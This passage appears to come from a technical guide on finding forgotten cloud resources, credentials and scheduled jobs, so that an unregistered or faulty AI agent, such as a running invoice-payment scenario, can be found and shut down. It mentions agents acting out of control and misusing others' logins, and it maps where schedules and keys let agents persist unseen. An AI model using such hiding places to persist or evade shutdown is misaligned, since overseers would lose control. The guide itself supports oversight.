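A company's cloud accounts are a good place to start looking for things missing from its registry, because the provider has to keep track of the machines, disks and addresses it charges for, although it does not know whether anyone still needs them.

An orphaned resource has no owner or parent left. A zombie resource is still running or still paid for, but nobody uses it. A resource can be both, like a disk left over from a deleted machine. But some orphans are still doing work, such as an invoice agent that keeps paying suppliers after its owner has left. In an emergency, that agent would be a much bigger problem than the disk.

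### How leftovers arise

Cloud providers leave some resources behind on purpose. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, deleting a virtual machine does not delete its disks unless the customer changes the default. Microsoft's *Find and delete unattached Azure managed and unmanaged disks* explains that this protects customers from losing data by accident, and that they keep paying for the disks. The machine's network interface also remains, according to Microsoft's *Azure Cost Optimisation Series*. A technician who deleted the invoice agent's machine on Azure could easily believe the agent was gone while its nightly schedule was still on the disk.

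Other leftovers come from deleting things in the wrong order. Many companies run their software on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one. AWS's *Delete a cluster* warns that customers who delete a cluster before the services running on it can leave behind load balancers, which spread incoming requests across machines. These load balancers can then prevent the customer from deleting the private network around them.

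A clean-up script can also fail halfway. Suppose a script deletes a cluster, its load balancer, its disks and its address, in that order, and crashes after deleting the cluster. If someone runs it again, it may stop at the first step because the cluster no longer exists, leaving the rest in place. A better script would skip missing items and finish by listing whatever remained.

People also forget about cloud resources. Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013) quotes two Netflix engineers who gave two examples: a cluster running the previous version of an application and an extra disk that nobody needed any more. A forgotten test cluster is more dangerous than a forgotten disk because any agents on it can keep running after the test ends.

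### Searching accounts, regions and resources

The technician should begin by listing the company's accounts, because a search of one account will not find resources in another. Large companies usually group their accounts under one organisation, so the technician can list them together. That list will not include an account that an employee opened with a credit card.

She then has to search every region in each account, including regions the company does not think it uses. Some services work worldwide but appear in only one region. Unkey, a software company, warns its engineers that they can manage AWS's Global Accelerator, which routes internet traffic, only through us-west-2. Someone who searched only European regions would miss it.

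Within each account, an inventory service can list most resources. AWS Config shows a customer's resources, how they relate to one another and how their settings have changed, according to AWS's *Delete unused Amazon Elastic Block Store (Amazon EBS) volumes*. These relationships can link a leftover resource to the deleted one it belonged to. *Deleting Dangling Resources*, a guide from the hosting company Porter, describes a manual version in which the customer copies the identifier of the deleted cluster's network and searches for load balancers with that identifier.

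After matching resources to owners, the technician has to decide which unmatched ones to deal with first. In an emergency, what a resource can do matters more than its cost, whereas a finance team would start with the most expensive.

| Leftover | Cost | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Small virtual machine with a service account | Low | Enter payments or start other machines |
| GPU cluster from an old test | High | Run many agents |
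| Load balancer | Low | Pass outside requests to any machines still behind it |
| Unattached disk | Low | Nothing until someone attaches it, but it may hold keys and schedules |
| Unused address | Very low | Nothing |

### What tagging rules enforce

Companies usually match resources to owners with tags. A tag is a label on a resource, made up of a key and a value, such as "owner: accounts payable". If every part of the invoice agent in the cloud account had the tag "system: invoice agent", one search would find the machine, its disk and its address.

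AWS tag policies control how tags are written, but they do not make anyone add a tag. According to AWS's *Tag policies*, a policy can require anyone who attaches the tag "CostCenter" to use the approved capitalisation and values. It can also block incorrect tags on resource types the company selects. But enforcement has no effect on resources created without tags, as AWS's *Understanding enforcement* explains. Huawei Cloud's *Overview of a Tag Policy* describes the same gap.

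Untagged resources do not appear as violations in the compliance results, according to AWS's *Evaluating organization-wide compliance*, so an account in which nobody had ever tagged anything would look compliant. Customers have to find untagged resources with a separate search. The organisation-wide results are also too old for an emergency, since AWS updates them only every 48 hours.

A customer who wants to refuse untagged resources needs a different feature, the service control policy, which can reject any creation request that lacks a given tag. Native's *AWS Tag Policies and Backup Policies Explained*, a security vendor's guide, adds that since November 2025 AWS can also check for required tag keys when customers create resources from configuration files. That check does not cover machines created through the website. A service control policy does, but it applies only to new requests,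 so older resources stay untagged, and it has no effect in accounts outside the organisation. People who must enter an owner to get a machine may also type anything. A service control policy can compare the value with a fixed list, which Native calls a crude check, but it cannot check whether the named owner has left.

Companies can also fill in missing tags automatically. One way is to have each resource inherit the tags of the account or project that contains it. This takes little effort, but the tags are often wrong. For example, another team's experiment in the finance department's account will be tagged as finance's.

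Tags can also be repaired after a resource is created. Cloud Custodian, an open-source tool that applies a company's rules to its cloud accounts, can tag a resource with its creator's name. Cloud Custodian's *AWS Cloud Control Common Actions* warns of a delay of several minutes, or hours in the worst case, so a machine that runs for ten minutes may be gone before it is tagged. If an agent created the machine, the tag may name the agent's account, and the technician still has to find the person responsible for the agent.

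### When 95% of spending is tagged

Suppose a company has found 1,000 cloud resources that cost $100,000 a month.

| | Resources | Monthly cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 700 | $95,000 | $136 |
| Untagged | 300 | $5,000 | $17 |

The finance team can report that 95% of spending is tagged, which is enough to divide the bill between departments. But the technician has 300 resources with no known owner. If the finance team tags the 60 most expensive of these, which together cost $4,000, the tagged share of spending rises to 99%, but the tagged share of resources rises only to 76%.

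The 70% figure matters more than the 95% figure for stopping a system, because a cheap machine can restart an agent as easily as an expensive one. It is still a rough guide, since it counts an unused address the same as a machine that can make payments. The company should count only the resources that can run programs or start other resources. If 40 of 100 such resources have no tag, the relevant figure is 60%, though it still covers only the resources the company has found.

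### How much capacity is idle

The best-known measurement of zombies covers ordinary servers. Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, used data from TSO Logic, a company whose tools find idle machines. They called a server comatose if it had shown no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for at least six months. In 2014, about 30% of some 4,000 servers at five facilities were comatose. In 2015, the share was 23% at seven other facilities. About 30% of virtual machines were also comatose.

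At the four original facilities that supplied data again in 2015, the share had fallen from 34% to 8%. Koomey and Taylor credit managers who acted once they saw how much money they were wasting. The study had no comparison group, but the drop is large enough to suggest that searching works.

The facilities were not a random sample, and the length of the observation is unclear. Koomey and Taylor count 5,760 15-minute intervals in their six months, but that is only 60 days. Their earlier estimate of 10 million comatose servers worldwide (Koomey and Taylor, 2015) is much weaker than the percentages because it rests partly on the first five facilities.

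Recent studies have looked mainly at GPUs, the expensive chips that run AI models, and their results range from about 3% idle to 95%. The highest figure comes from Cast AI, which sells software for reducing this waste and found average GPU use of 5% across 23,000 clusters (Knowles, 2026, *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*). Cast AI took its measurements before customers switched on its automation, according to the *2026 State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026). Companies that approach such a vendor probably have more waste than most, and a GPU that is 5% busy is still in use, so it does not count as a zombie.

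Sheinberg, Gupta and Li came closer to measuring zombies in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026). They monitored 319 GPUs at a university ten times a second and analysed ten days of data from autumn 2024. The GPUs' computing units were busy 29% of the time overall, but jobs that never used their GPU took up just 2.82% of the reserved time. Most of that came from jobs lasting more than eight hours, which were 0.6% of all jobs. Users had to request a time limit for each job, and about a third of jobs ran until they reached it. Forgotten jobs on this cluster therefore end by themselves. A rented cloud machine usually runs until somebody stops it, so the share of zombies is likely to be higher in company clouds.

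Some idle time is only a pause in a running program. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tracked 756 GPUs in an academic cluster for 31 days in February and March 2026. Programs were loaded but doing almost nothing for 19.7% of their running time, counting only pauses of at least five seconds. Many of these programs were probably waiting for data.

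Other capacity is idle on purpose. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a cluster of 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba, where models answering live requests had a median GPU use of 6%. Teams there reserve extra GPUs for busy hours, breakdowns and peak events. Removing these GPUs because they looked idle at midnight could cause a failure the next day.

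Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analysed about 40 million job records from the same cluster. In 52.7% of them, the job had been given a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to run. This is a share of records rather than hours, so a job that failed within a minute counts as much as one that held its GPUs for a month.

None of these studies checked whether the idle machines still had an owner, so they don't measure what share of resources are orphans. They do show that low use is poor evidence that a resource is safe to delete.

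### Marking, waiting and deleting

Netflix built Janitor Monkey to clean up its own AWS accounts and released it to the public in 2013. According to Computerworld, the tool marks a resource that looks unused, emails its owner, and later deletes it. Janitor Monkey's replacement, Swabbie, checks each resource again just before deleting it.

Cloud Custodian lets companies write their own rules. In *EBS*, its guide to clearing up AWS disks, one rule marks every unattached disk for deletion after a set number of days. A second removes the mark if somebody reattaches the disk, and a third deletes the disks that are still marked. The consultancy Rapyder points out that the third rule does not run by itself, so the company has to run it on the due date. The clean-up therefore usually depends on a scheduled job, which somebody can also forget.

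Emailing the owner works well for zombies but badly for orphans. If the owner has left, nobody answers, and the tool cannot distinguish this silence from agreement.

A waiting period helps only if someone is likely to need the resource before it ends. Suppose a job uses a disk once every P days, and the tool waits d days, starting at a random point in the cycle. If d is shorter than P, then:

chance that the job needs the disk during the wait = d/P

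With a 30-day wait, the chance is about 33% for a quarterly job and 8% for a yearly one. The tool would usually delete the disk that holds last year's tax records before anyone needed it. Providers' advice tools have a similar weakness, because they assess each machine by its use over a fixed recent period, according to *CLOUDADV* (2026), a paper on choosing machine sizes.

Deleting the wrong disk can be irreversible, since Azure customers cannot recover a deleted disk. Microsoft offers a script that only lists unattached disks on its first run and deletes them on a second, so somebody can review the list in between. According to Microsoft, Azure also records when each disk was detached, which lets reviewers start with those detached the longest. AWS's automated procedure can save a copy of each disk before deleting it.

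Quarantine is a better way to stop an agent than deletion. The technician shuts down the machine, blocks its network access and disables its account, but keeps the disk. IT staff call this a scream test because they wait to see who complains. If the resource turns out to be important, the technician can switch it back on, and if it belonged to the faulty agent, the disk may show what the agent did. The technician should label the disk clearly, because anyone who starts a machine from it or from a saved copy may restart the agent.

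### Names that still point to deleted resources

Deleting a machine can also create a danger if the company forgets to remove its domain name. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as invoices.example.com into internet addresses, which cloud providers reuse. After the company gives up the machine's address, another customer can rent it, and the old name will then lead to that customer.

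*Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020), a study of web security, uses the term "dangling records" for DNS entries that still point to addresses their owner has given up. An attacker can rent addresses in quick succession until one matches a dangling record. Names that point to an expired account at an outside service are also at risk if a stranger can claim the account.

Suppose the invoice company deletes its agent's machine and gives up the address but keeps the name. The email provider still sends a notification to that name whenever an invoice arrives, but the notification now goes to a stranger who has been given the old address. If other agents trust the name, the stranger could also send them false answers.

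*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) summarises earlier counts of dangling records. One found more than 700,000 domains pointing to cloud addresses that anyone could rent, and another found 13,532 potentially vulnerable domains. The counts used different methods, so they cannot show a trend. The paper also documents real cases in which attackers took over abandoned resources.

The company can avoid the problem by removing the DNS name before it gives up the address. An inventory of resources will not show names the company has already forgotten, because the resources behind them no longer exist. To find those names, somebody has to go through the company's DNS records and check that it still controls whatever each one points to.

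## Finding agents through their accounts and keys

A search of the company's cloud accounts finds only what the company rents, so it would miss an agent on an employee's laptop or on a supplier's servers. But if that agent enters payments, it has to log in to the accounting system, which lists every account and key with access.

To act on a protected system, even an unregistered agent has to present a non-human identity, such as an account, key or token, or use a person's login. The technician can therefore start with the systems she wants to protect and work backwards to the agents that use them.

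### The identities an agent uses

The invoice agent has a service account, an account created for a program instead of a person. The accounting system uses this account to decide what the agent may do. The harness attaches an API key to a request to show that it comes from that account.

An OAuth token lets a program act for a person without having the person's password. If an employee wants an agent to sort her email, she clicks "allow", and the email provider issues a token that covers her mailbox. A certificate is a file signed by a recognised authority. A program presents it along with proof that it holds the matching secret key. An agent might use a certificate to connect to a bank.

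A workload identity belongs to a running program. The cloud platform checks where the program is running and gives it a short-lived credential, so nobody has to store a key. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, a workload identity shows which execution is making a request and on which machine.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that a single agent may have credentials for a customer database, email, cloud machines and payments at once. That gives the technician four places to find it. But the number of identities is a poor guide to the number of agents, because a count of identities would include that agent four times and would include four agents with a shared key only once.

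Companies also keep worse track of these identities than of their employees. HR tells IT when somebody joins, moves or leaves, but a developer can create a service account during a project without telling anyone. If the developer forgets about it, the account becomes a permanent, unmonitored route to whatever data it can read, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### From an identity to an agent

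The technician first lists the identities in each system that an agent could damage, such as the accounting system, the mailboxes and the cloud accounts. She should also list the company's keys at the AI model's provider, because an agent that only reads public web pages needs no login but still needs a key to use a hosted model. The search will miss an agent that runs its own model and uses no protected systems, or one that reaches a model through an employee's private subscription.

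For each identity, she then records when it was last used and the internet address the request came from. The address is only a clue, because an office or cloud network often sends the traffic of many machines through one address.

Next, she links each identity to a workload (the program that uses it) and to a person. She can compare addresses and times with the company's list of machines, and ask whoever created the identity. She will usually need more than one log. Unit 42, the incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined more than 750 cyber incidents in 2025 and needed evidence from at least two sources in 87% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*.

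She can now sort the identities into three groups. Used identities have a known program and a known owner. Dormant identities have shown no activity for a set period, such as 90 days. Unexplained identities are active, but nobody knows which program is using them.

Unexplained accounts and keys should be investigated first, because an unregistered agent would turn up among them. Dormant identities need the same caution as idle disks, so disabling them is safer than deleting them.

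When the technician at the invoice company looks up the agent's service account, she sees that its last request came at 15:58 today. The account has two keys. The main key made that request from the virtual machine's address, which fits the coordinator and its subagents. The test key made its last request on Thursday morning, from a laptop in the finance department.

The test key is therefore unexplained. Suppose the laptop's owner found it in an old script and gave it to a small agent that adds up each month's payments. That agent doesn't appear in any registry or on any cloud bill. The technician would have missed it if she had checked only when the account was last used, and not when each key was last used.

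Disabling both keys does not stop any running process, but it prevents any coordinator that a trigger starts later from logging in and entering payments. The keys are therefore a good place to start in an emergency, when the technician has not yet found every trigger.

### How many identities there are

Checking one service account might take a few minutes, but a company has many. Several identity software companies publish ratios of machine to human identities. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives 109 to 1, while Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives 144 to 1. VentureBeat's *Machine identities outnumber humans 82 to 1* reports an earlier figure from CyberArk, and TechIntelPro's *ManageEngine study machine identities now 100x human* reports one from ManageEngine.

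| Source | Machine identities per human identity | Where the figure comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | 109 | Survey of 2,930 security leaders, 2026 | Machine identities, including AI agents |
| CyberArk, in VentureBeat | 82 | CyberArk's research, 2025 | Machine identities |
| ManageEngine, in TechIntelPro | 100 or more | Survey of 515 people in the US and Canada | Service accounts, API keys, bots, agents and certificates |
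| Entro Security | 144 | Identities found in companies' systems, first half of 2025 | Non-human identities |

These companies count identities differently. By ManageEngine's list of what counts as an identity, published in Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*, the invoice agent, its service account and its two keys could be four identities, while a company that counted only accounts would count one.

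Entro's figure is the best supported, because Entro analysed 27 million identities in real companies, as Cabra explains in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*. But companies that let an identity vendor examine their systems may not be typical.

The number of human identities in the ratio is also uncertain. Respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey expected machine identities to grow by 77% over the next year and human identities by 56%. Few companies plan to hire that quickly, so the human identities are probably accounts rather than people, and one employee may have several. If both forecasts came true, the ratio would rise from 109 to about 124.

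All the sources report rapid growth. Entro's ratio was 92 a year earlier, and Palo Alto Networks' *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* reports a rise from 82 to 109 in a year. According to VentureBeat, users of Microsoft's Copilot Studio created more than a million agents in a single quarter. The ratio can also rise when a company makes its agents easier to find, for example by replacing one key shared by ten agents with ten separate keys.

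At a ratio of 109 to 1, a company with 1,000 human identities has 109,000 non-human ones. Spending two minutes on each would take about 3,600 hours, nearly two people's work for a year, so it makes sense to begin with the few systems where an agent could do the most harm.

### Forgotten, copied and overpowered identities

OWASP (2025), a non-profit software security group, lists ten risks of non-human identities. According to Skverer's *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), experts from five security companies ranked the risks by how easily an attacker could exploit them, how much damage they could do, how common they are and how hard they are to detect. That ranking suits a company worried about intruders, but some of the lower-ranked risks are among the worst obstacles to finding agents.

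The first item on the list is improper offboarding, which means failing to remove an identity that nobody needs any more. *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025), a revision of OWASP's text on GitHub, distinguishes three forms: dormant identities, whose program has gone; orphaned identities, whose owner has left; and keys that the company does not replace after an employee who knew them leaves.

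The revision gives the example of a developer who builds an important application and then leaves. A new team takes over without realising that the application relies on an access key. The key's registry entry might name the right team, but the team could tell a technician nothing about the key. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* says that dormant identities often come from applications that a company used for a single task, such as moving data. Only 12% of organisations in ManageEngine's survey had automated the management of machine identities from creation to removal.

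Secret leakage, which includes developers copying keys into code, is second. After a leak, any number of programs may use a key that the provider still lists only once. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* analyses data from 6,943 machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in late 2025 that stole keys from developers' computers and the servers that build their software. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of nearly nine places per secret.

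The fifth is giving an identity more power than it needs. This affects the search because a powerful identity can often create new keys or read keys that belong to others. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found a major international bank's AWS credentials in a public file on the web. The credentials gave full control of several services, including the one where AWS customers store their other secrets. Entro reports that one in 20 machine identities on AWS has full administrator rights.

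For each identity like this, the technician has to search the logs for any keys it created, then repeat the search for each new key that can create more. Disabling a key may not cancel tokens that programs have already obtained with it. If a program exchanged its key for a one-hour token at 16:09 and she disables the key at 16:10, some systems will accept the token until 17:09.

### How long leaked keys keep working

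The evidence for OWASP's seventh risk, long-lived secrets, is better than for most of the others. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed keys, detected 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. Of these, 1.28 million were for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them still worked.

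GitGuardian reports that the total rose by 34%, but this depends on a count of about 21 million for 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes an earlier GitGuardian figure of 23.8 million for that year, which would make the rise about 21%. Code changes on public GitHub grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per change fell. *API Secrets* warns that such counts depend on how a vendor defines and detects a secret, and that detecting one does not prove it works.

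GitGuardian's retests are more useful for finding agents because they show which keys still work. In January 2026, 64% of the secrets GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. For secrets leaked in 2025, the figure was 77%, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026).

Between the last two tests, owners cancelled only about 9% of the 2022 secrets that still worked (1 − 64/70). At that rate, it would take more than seven years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of cutting off a working system. They would have less to fear if they knew which programs used each key, so a poor inventory is probably one reason leaked keys keep working for so long.

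In an independent study, Demir and colleagues searched September 2025 data from about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months. The true number of exposed keys is higher, because the researchers looked only for keys they could test safely.

They then emailed the affected organisations and rechecked the keys daily. After two weeks, the number of keys visible on the websites had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. After 172 days, 44% of the keys that originally worked had stopped working. Some organisations seem to have thought that deleting a key from a web page was enough, although anyone with an old copy of the page could still use the key.

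Owners can also be wrong about what their keys do. One developer of firmware for radio transmitters told the researchers that his exposed key could only read public code. When he checked, he found that it gave full access to his code, including permission to change it. The technician should check a key's permissions herself instead of relying on its owner's description.

### Shared keys and borrowed logins

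Reuse of one identity by several programs ranks only ninth on OWASP's list, but it hides agents more than most of the other items do. If three agents use the same key, the accounting system's log shows which key was used to enter a wrong payment, but not which agent used it. An earlier Entro study found that 60% of non-human identities were used by more than one application, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

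Reid and colleagues list shared credentials as one reason an organisation may know that an agent caused harm but not who authorised it. The same happens when one agent serves several people and nobody records whose task it is doing. Shared keys also make it harder to stop a single agent. When the AWS customer cut off a runaway agent, other sessions broke too.

A technician can find out which programs use a shared key by replacing it. She gives each program she knows about its own new key, then disables the old one and watches for failed requests. Any program still trying the old key is missing from her list, and the log may show its address. But a program that runs once a quarter may not make a failed request for three months.

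The tenth risk on OWASP's list is people using machine accounts. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) describes developers who use a service account for manual work, which makes it hard to know who is responsible if someone misuses the account. None of the ten headings covers an agent that acts under a person's login. This is at least as serious for an inventory, because a list of non-human identities will not include the login and the agent's actions will look like the employee's own.

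To find agents that use employees' accounts, a technician can look for accounts that make hundreds of requests a minute or stay active all night. This would miss an agent that works slowly during office hours. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents never operate under their users' credentials, which would remove the problem for agents set up this way.

An agent may use the wrong person's login. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines this risk by giving agents a shared memory that contains the logins of 99 simulated users. If an agent uses somebody else's login from that memory, its actions will appear in the log under the name of a person who had nothing to do with the task.

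### Giving each agent its own identity

The obvious fix is to give every agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the agent instance, its operator, who authorised it, its tools, and the limits and duration of its authority.

Microsoft says that Entra Agent ID, its system for giving agents identities, is now generally available. A company first creates a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent. According to the security company Semperis, the credentials belong to the blueprint, and the individual agents have no passwords or certificates of their own. This leaves fewer secrets for people to copy.

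The blueprint is also a valuable target for attackers. Anyone who can add a credential to it can act as every agent created from it, even in other companies' directories, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026). All of these agents also inherit the permissions granted to the blueprint, so some may get permissions they don't need.

Logs do not always label an agent as one, even when it has its own identity. Microsoft acknowledges that the activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach a company's Microsoft data, do not currently distinguish agents from other identities. They list an agent as an application. Some agents also have a second account for systems that accept only user accounts, and the logs list that account as a user. To tell which identities are agents, an administrator has to combine these logs with the sign-in logs.

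Entra also does not suit every agent, because Microsoft requires agents to be "confidential clients", meaning programs that can store a secret securely, such as those running on a server. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) lists this requirement among the constraints that have taken up hours of its engineers' time. An agent installed on employees' laptops would probably need a server to sign in for it.

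SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities that works with programs on many kinds of machine. The system checks facts about a program, such as which machine it runs on, then gives it a short-lived identity document, either a certificate or a signed token. If the document lasts ten minutes, a stolen copy works for at most ten minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that companies use credentials of this kind and review machine access as often as they review people's.

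Short-lived credentials do not stop a faulty agent still running in an approved place, because the system keeps renewing them, so the technician has to withdraw the approval. A workload identity also shows which program is running but not which model or instructions it is using, according to *AI Identity*. If the invoice agent's three subagents ran inside the coordinator's process, all four would share one identity, and the technician would again have to guess which of them entered the wrong amount.

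Giving each run its own identity would solve that problem. The invoice agent would need 21,460 identities a year, although only about four would be valid at any moment. The company would have to keep records of the expired ones, since the clerk may not notice a wrong payment until weeks later.

None of this affects an unregistered agent that still has an old API key. The agent on the finance laptop would keep using the test key until the accounting system stopped accepting it.

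## Finding scheduled jobs and deferred wake-ups

By 16:10 the technician has killed the coordinator and disabled both keys. If she now lists every process on the virtual machine, she won't see the retry due at 21:40 or the nightly job due at 02:00, because neither has a process yet.

To find a scheduled job, the technician needs to list the triggers in the scheduler, because a trigger is there all the time and the job may rarely be running. A job that runs for five minutes once a week is active for 5 of the week's 10,080 minutes, so a process listing made at a random moment has about a 0.05% chance of including it. A tool that records every process as it starts would do better, but a month of its records would still miss a quarterly job about two times in three.

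### Schedulers on the company's own systems

The technician could easily check only the schedulers she uses and forget the rest, so it helps to start with someone else's list. One is MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2021), part of a public catalogue of intruders' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Intruders use schedulers to relaunch their programs after a reboot. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to MITRE, includes cron, systemd timers, one-off "at" jobs, Windows scheduled tasks, and jobs on container clusters under *Scheduled Task/Job*.

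An older list from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense also included launchd, which still starts scheduled jobs on Macs. Someone working only from the newer list would miss it. The last four rows of this table are not among the five places either.

| Where to look | How to list the jobs | What the listing misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cron (Linux) | `crontab -l` for each account, plus the system-wide files in `/etc` | Other accounts' jobs, if she checks only her own |
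| "At" jobs | `atq`, as administrator | The commands, which she has to open one by one |
| Systemd timers | `systemctl list-timers --all` | Timers that belong to individual users |
| Windows scheduled tasks | Task Scheduler, or `schtasks /query` | Tasks her account has no permission to see |
| Kubernetes CronJobs | `kubectl get cronjobs --all-namespaces` | Other clusters |
| Cloud schedulers | The provider's list, in each account and region | Accounts nobody told her about |
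| Message queues | The number of delayed messages in each queue | Usually, what each message will start |
| Workflow engines | The open workflows, then the timers in each | The timers, if she reads only the list of workflows |
| Build pipelines | The schedules in each code repository and in the build service's settings | Repositories she cannot open |

Cron starts commands at times written in a table, and each account can have its own table. The invoice agent's nightly job is a line in the service account's table. If the technician runs `crontab -l` from her own account, she sees her own empty table and might conclude that the machine has no scheduled jobs. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense points out that schedulers can also run a job under a more powerful account. The account that owns a process may therefore not belong to the person who scheduled it.

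A systemd timer is a file that controls a service, and the service has a separate file with the same name, according to MITRE ATT&CK. Stopping the service leaves the timer in place to start it again. Cron skips any run missed while the machine was off, but an administrator can set a systemd timer to make up for a missed run as soon as the machine is back on. If the nightly job used such a timer, the colleague who turned the machine on next month to fetch a file would start the agent within minutes, whatever the time of day.

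Kubernetes, the most common software for managing containers on a cluster, calls its scheduled jobs CronJobs. Suspending a CronJob prevents new runs but does not stop those already under way. To catch intruders' jobs, MITRE ATT&CK suggests looking for new containers whose names are missing from a baseline of the previous 30 days. This check would miss a forgotten agent that had run every night for a year, because its name would be in the baseline.

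Build pipelines, which test and release a company's code, often run on a nightly schedule too. An agent can run inside a pipeline without a permanent machine, because the build service provides a machine for a few minutes and then removes it.

### Delayed messages, retries and timers

The invoice agent's retry is a message in a queue, a service that holds work until a program is ready for it. The technician can see that the queue has one delayed message but probably can't see its contents. If other programs use the same queue, emptying it would delete their work too. She should pause delivery and let someone who knows the system remove the message.

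Disabling the keys does not end the retries. If every login now fails and the coordinator queues another retry six hours after each failure, it will try again at 21:40, 03:40, 09:40 and so on. Many systems limit the number of attempts. Some then move the message to a separate queue for failures, and the retries can start again if a colleague later resends everything in that queue.

Killing a program can also cause a retry. Many queues keep a message until the program that took it confirms the work is done, and deliver it again if no confirmation arrives. If the coordinator had taken its batch from such a queue, the next coordinator would get the same batch and might enter some payments twice.

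Workflow engines such as Temporal manage jobs with many steps and save each job's progress in a database. A Temporal workflow can wait 30 days for a supplier's reply without a dedicated process. Temporal still lists it as running, so a technician who finds no matching process may think the entry is a mistake. When the 30 days are up, Temporal gives the next step to any available worker, a program that carries out workflow steps. If the technician has shut down all the workers, the step waits until somebody restarts one.

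### Schedules inside agent products

Chat assistants and coding agents have their own schedulers, and many of these run on the provider's machines, so the commands above won't find them. The table is based on OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, OpenClaw's *How automations work* and the manuals for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

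| Product | Where the schedule is | Who can list it | When something goes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | The user's ChatGPT account | The user, and Enterprise customers through a compliance interface | Deleting the chat pauses the task |
| Codex automations | The Codex app | The user | Project automations do not run while the app is closed or the project is missing from the disk |
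| Claude cloud tasks | The user's Claude account | The user | Runs continue with the laptop off; the task turns off after 72 hours without its GitHub connection |
| Claude desktop tasks | The user's computer | The user | Runs stop while the computer sleeps, with one catch-up run when it wakes |
| Claude Code loops | One session | Whoever is using that session | Loops end with the session, but some return if the user resumes it |
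| Gemini Spark schedules | The user's Google account | The user | Deleting the thread deletes them; ending the subscription pauses them |
| OpenClaw jobs | A database on the machine that runs OpenClaw | Anyone who can use its commands | Jobs survive a restart |

OpenAI allows each Enterprise user up to 15 active scheduled tasks, so a company with 1,000 users could have 15,000. The company could export a list of them, but the export leaves out the links users create to share tasks. Anyone who schedules a task from such a link gets a separate copy, and deleting the link does not delete the copies. After finding one faulty task, the technician has to look for copies in other people's accounts. Asking employees what they have scheduled would also miss some tasks, because ChatGPT may create a weekly finance update by itself when a user connects a financial account.

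Anthropic now calls its routines "scheduled tasks", although the old name remains in some menus. The owner of a company's Claude organisation can turn off cloud tasks for every member with one setting, which stops existing tasks from running and prevents new ones. In an emergency, the setting is better than a list of tasks because it also stops tasks that nobody has found. But it stops every useful cloud task too, and somebody still has to check for runs that had already begun.

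Claude's desktop tasks run on the employee's own computer. According to Anthropic, when the computer wakes, the app checks the previous seven days and makes one catch-up run for each task that missed any. Someone who opens a sleeping laptop to look for a faulty agent may therefore start it. Searching the disk can also mislead, because the folder containing a task's instructions remains after the user deletes the task, and the instruction file does not show the schedule or whether the task is active.

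The place to look for a scheduled task can change without anyone in the company changing it. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, about its agent for office work, explains that on individual plans, tasks created on a user's computer move to the cloud automatically. A task that used to stop when the laptop closed now keeps running. Anthropic's *Set up routines* describes another place to look, a team's chat channel, where members can give Claude standing jobs.

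Google offers Gemini Spark only to people with personal accounts, so an employee who uses it for work does so outside the company's systems. Each user can have 50 active schedules. Cancelling the subscription pauses them, but tasks already in progress continue until they finish. Ordinary Gemini chats have a separate feature, scheduled actions, with its own settings page. 9to5Google reported a limit of ten active scheduled actions at launch.

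Claude Code ends forgotten loops after seven days, but automations in CoCo, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, run indefinitely unless the user sets an end. A forgotten daily job would run about seven times in Claude Code and 365 times a year in CoCo.

A user can also have a schedule without opening the scheduler. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, Codex can create an automation during a conversation, and so can a skill, which is a saved set of instructions for a particular kind of work. Claude Code's session tasks are hard to find because someone has to open the right session to see them, and a session can hold up to 50. According to Anthropic, an administrator who cannot find them all can turn off the session scheduler on a machine with a single setting.

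### Wake-ups and notes in an agent's memory

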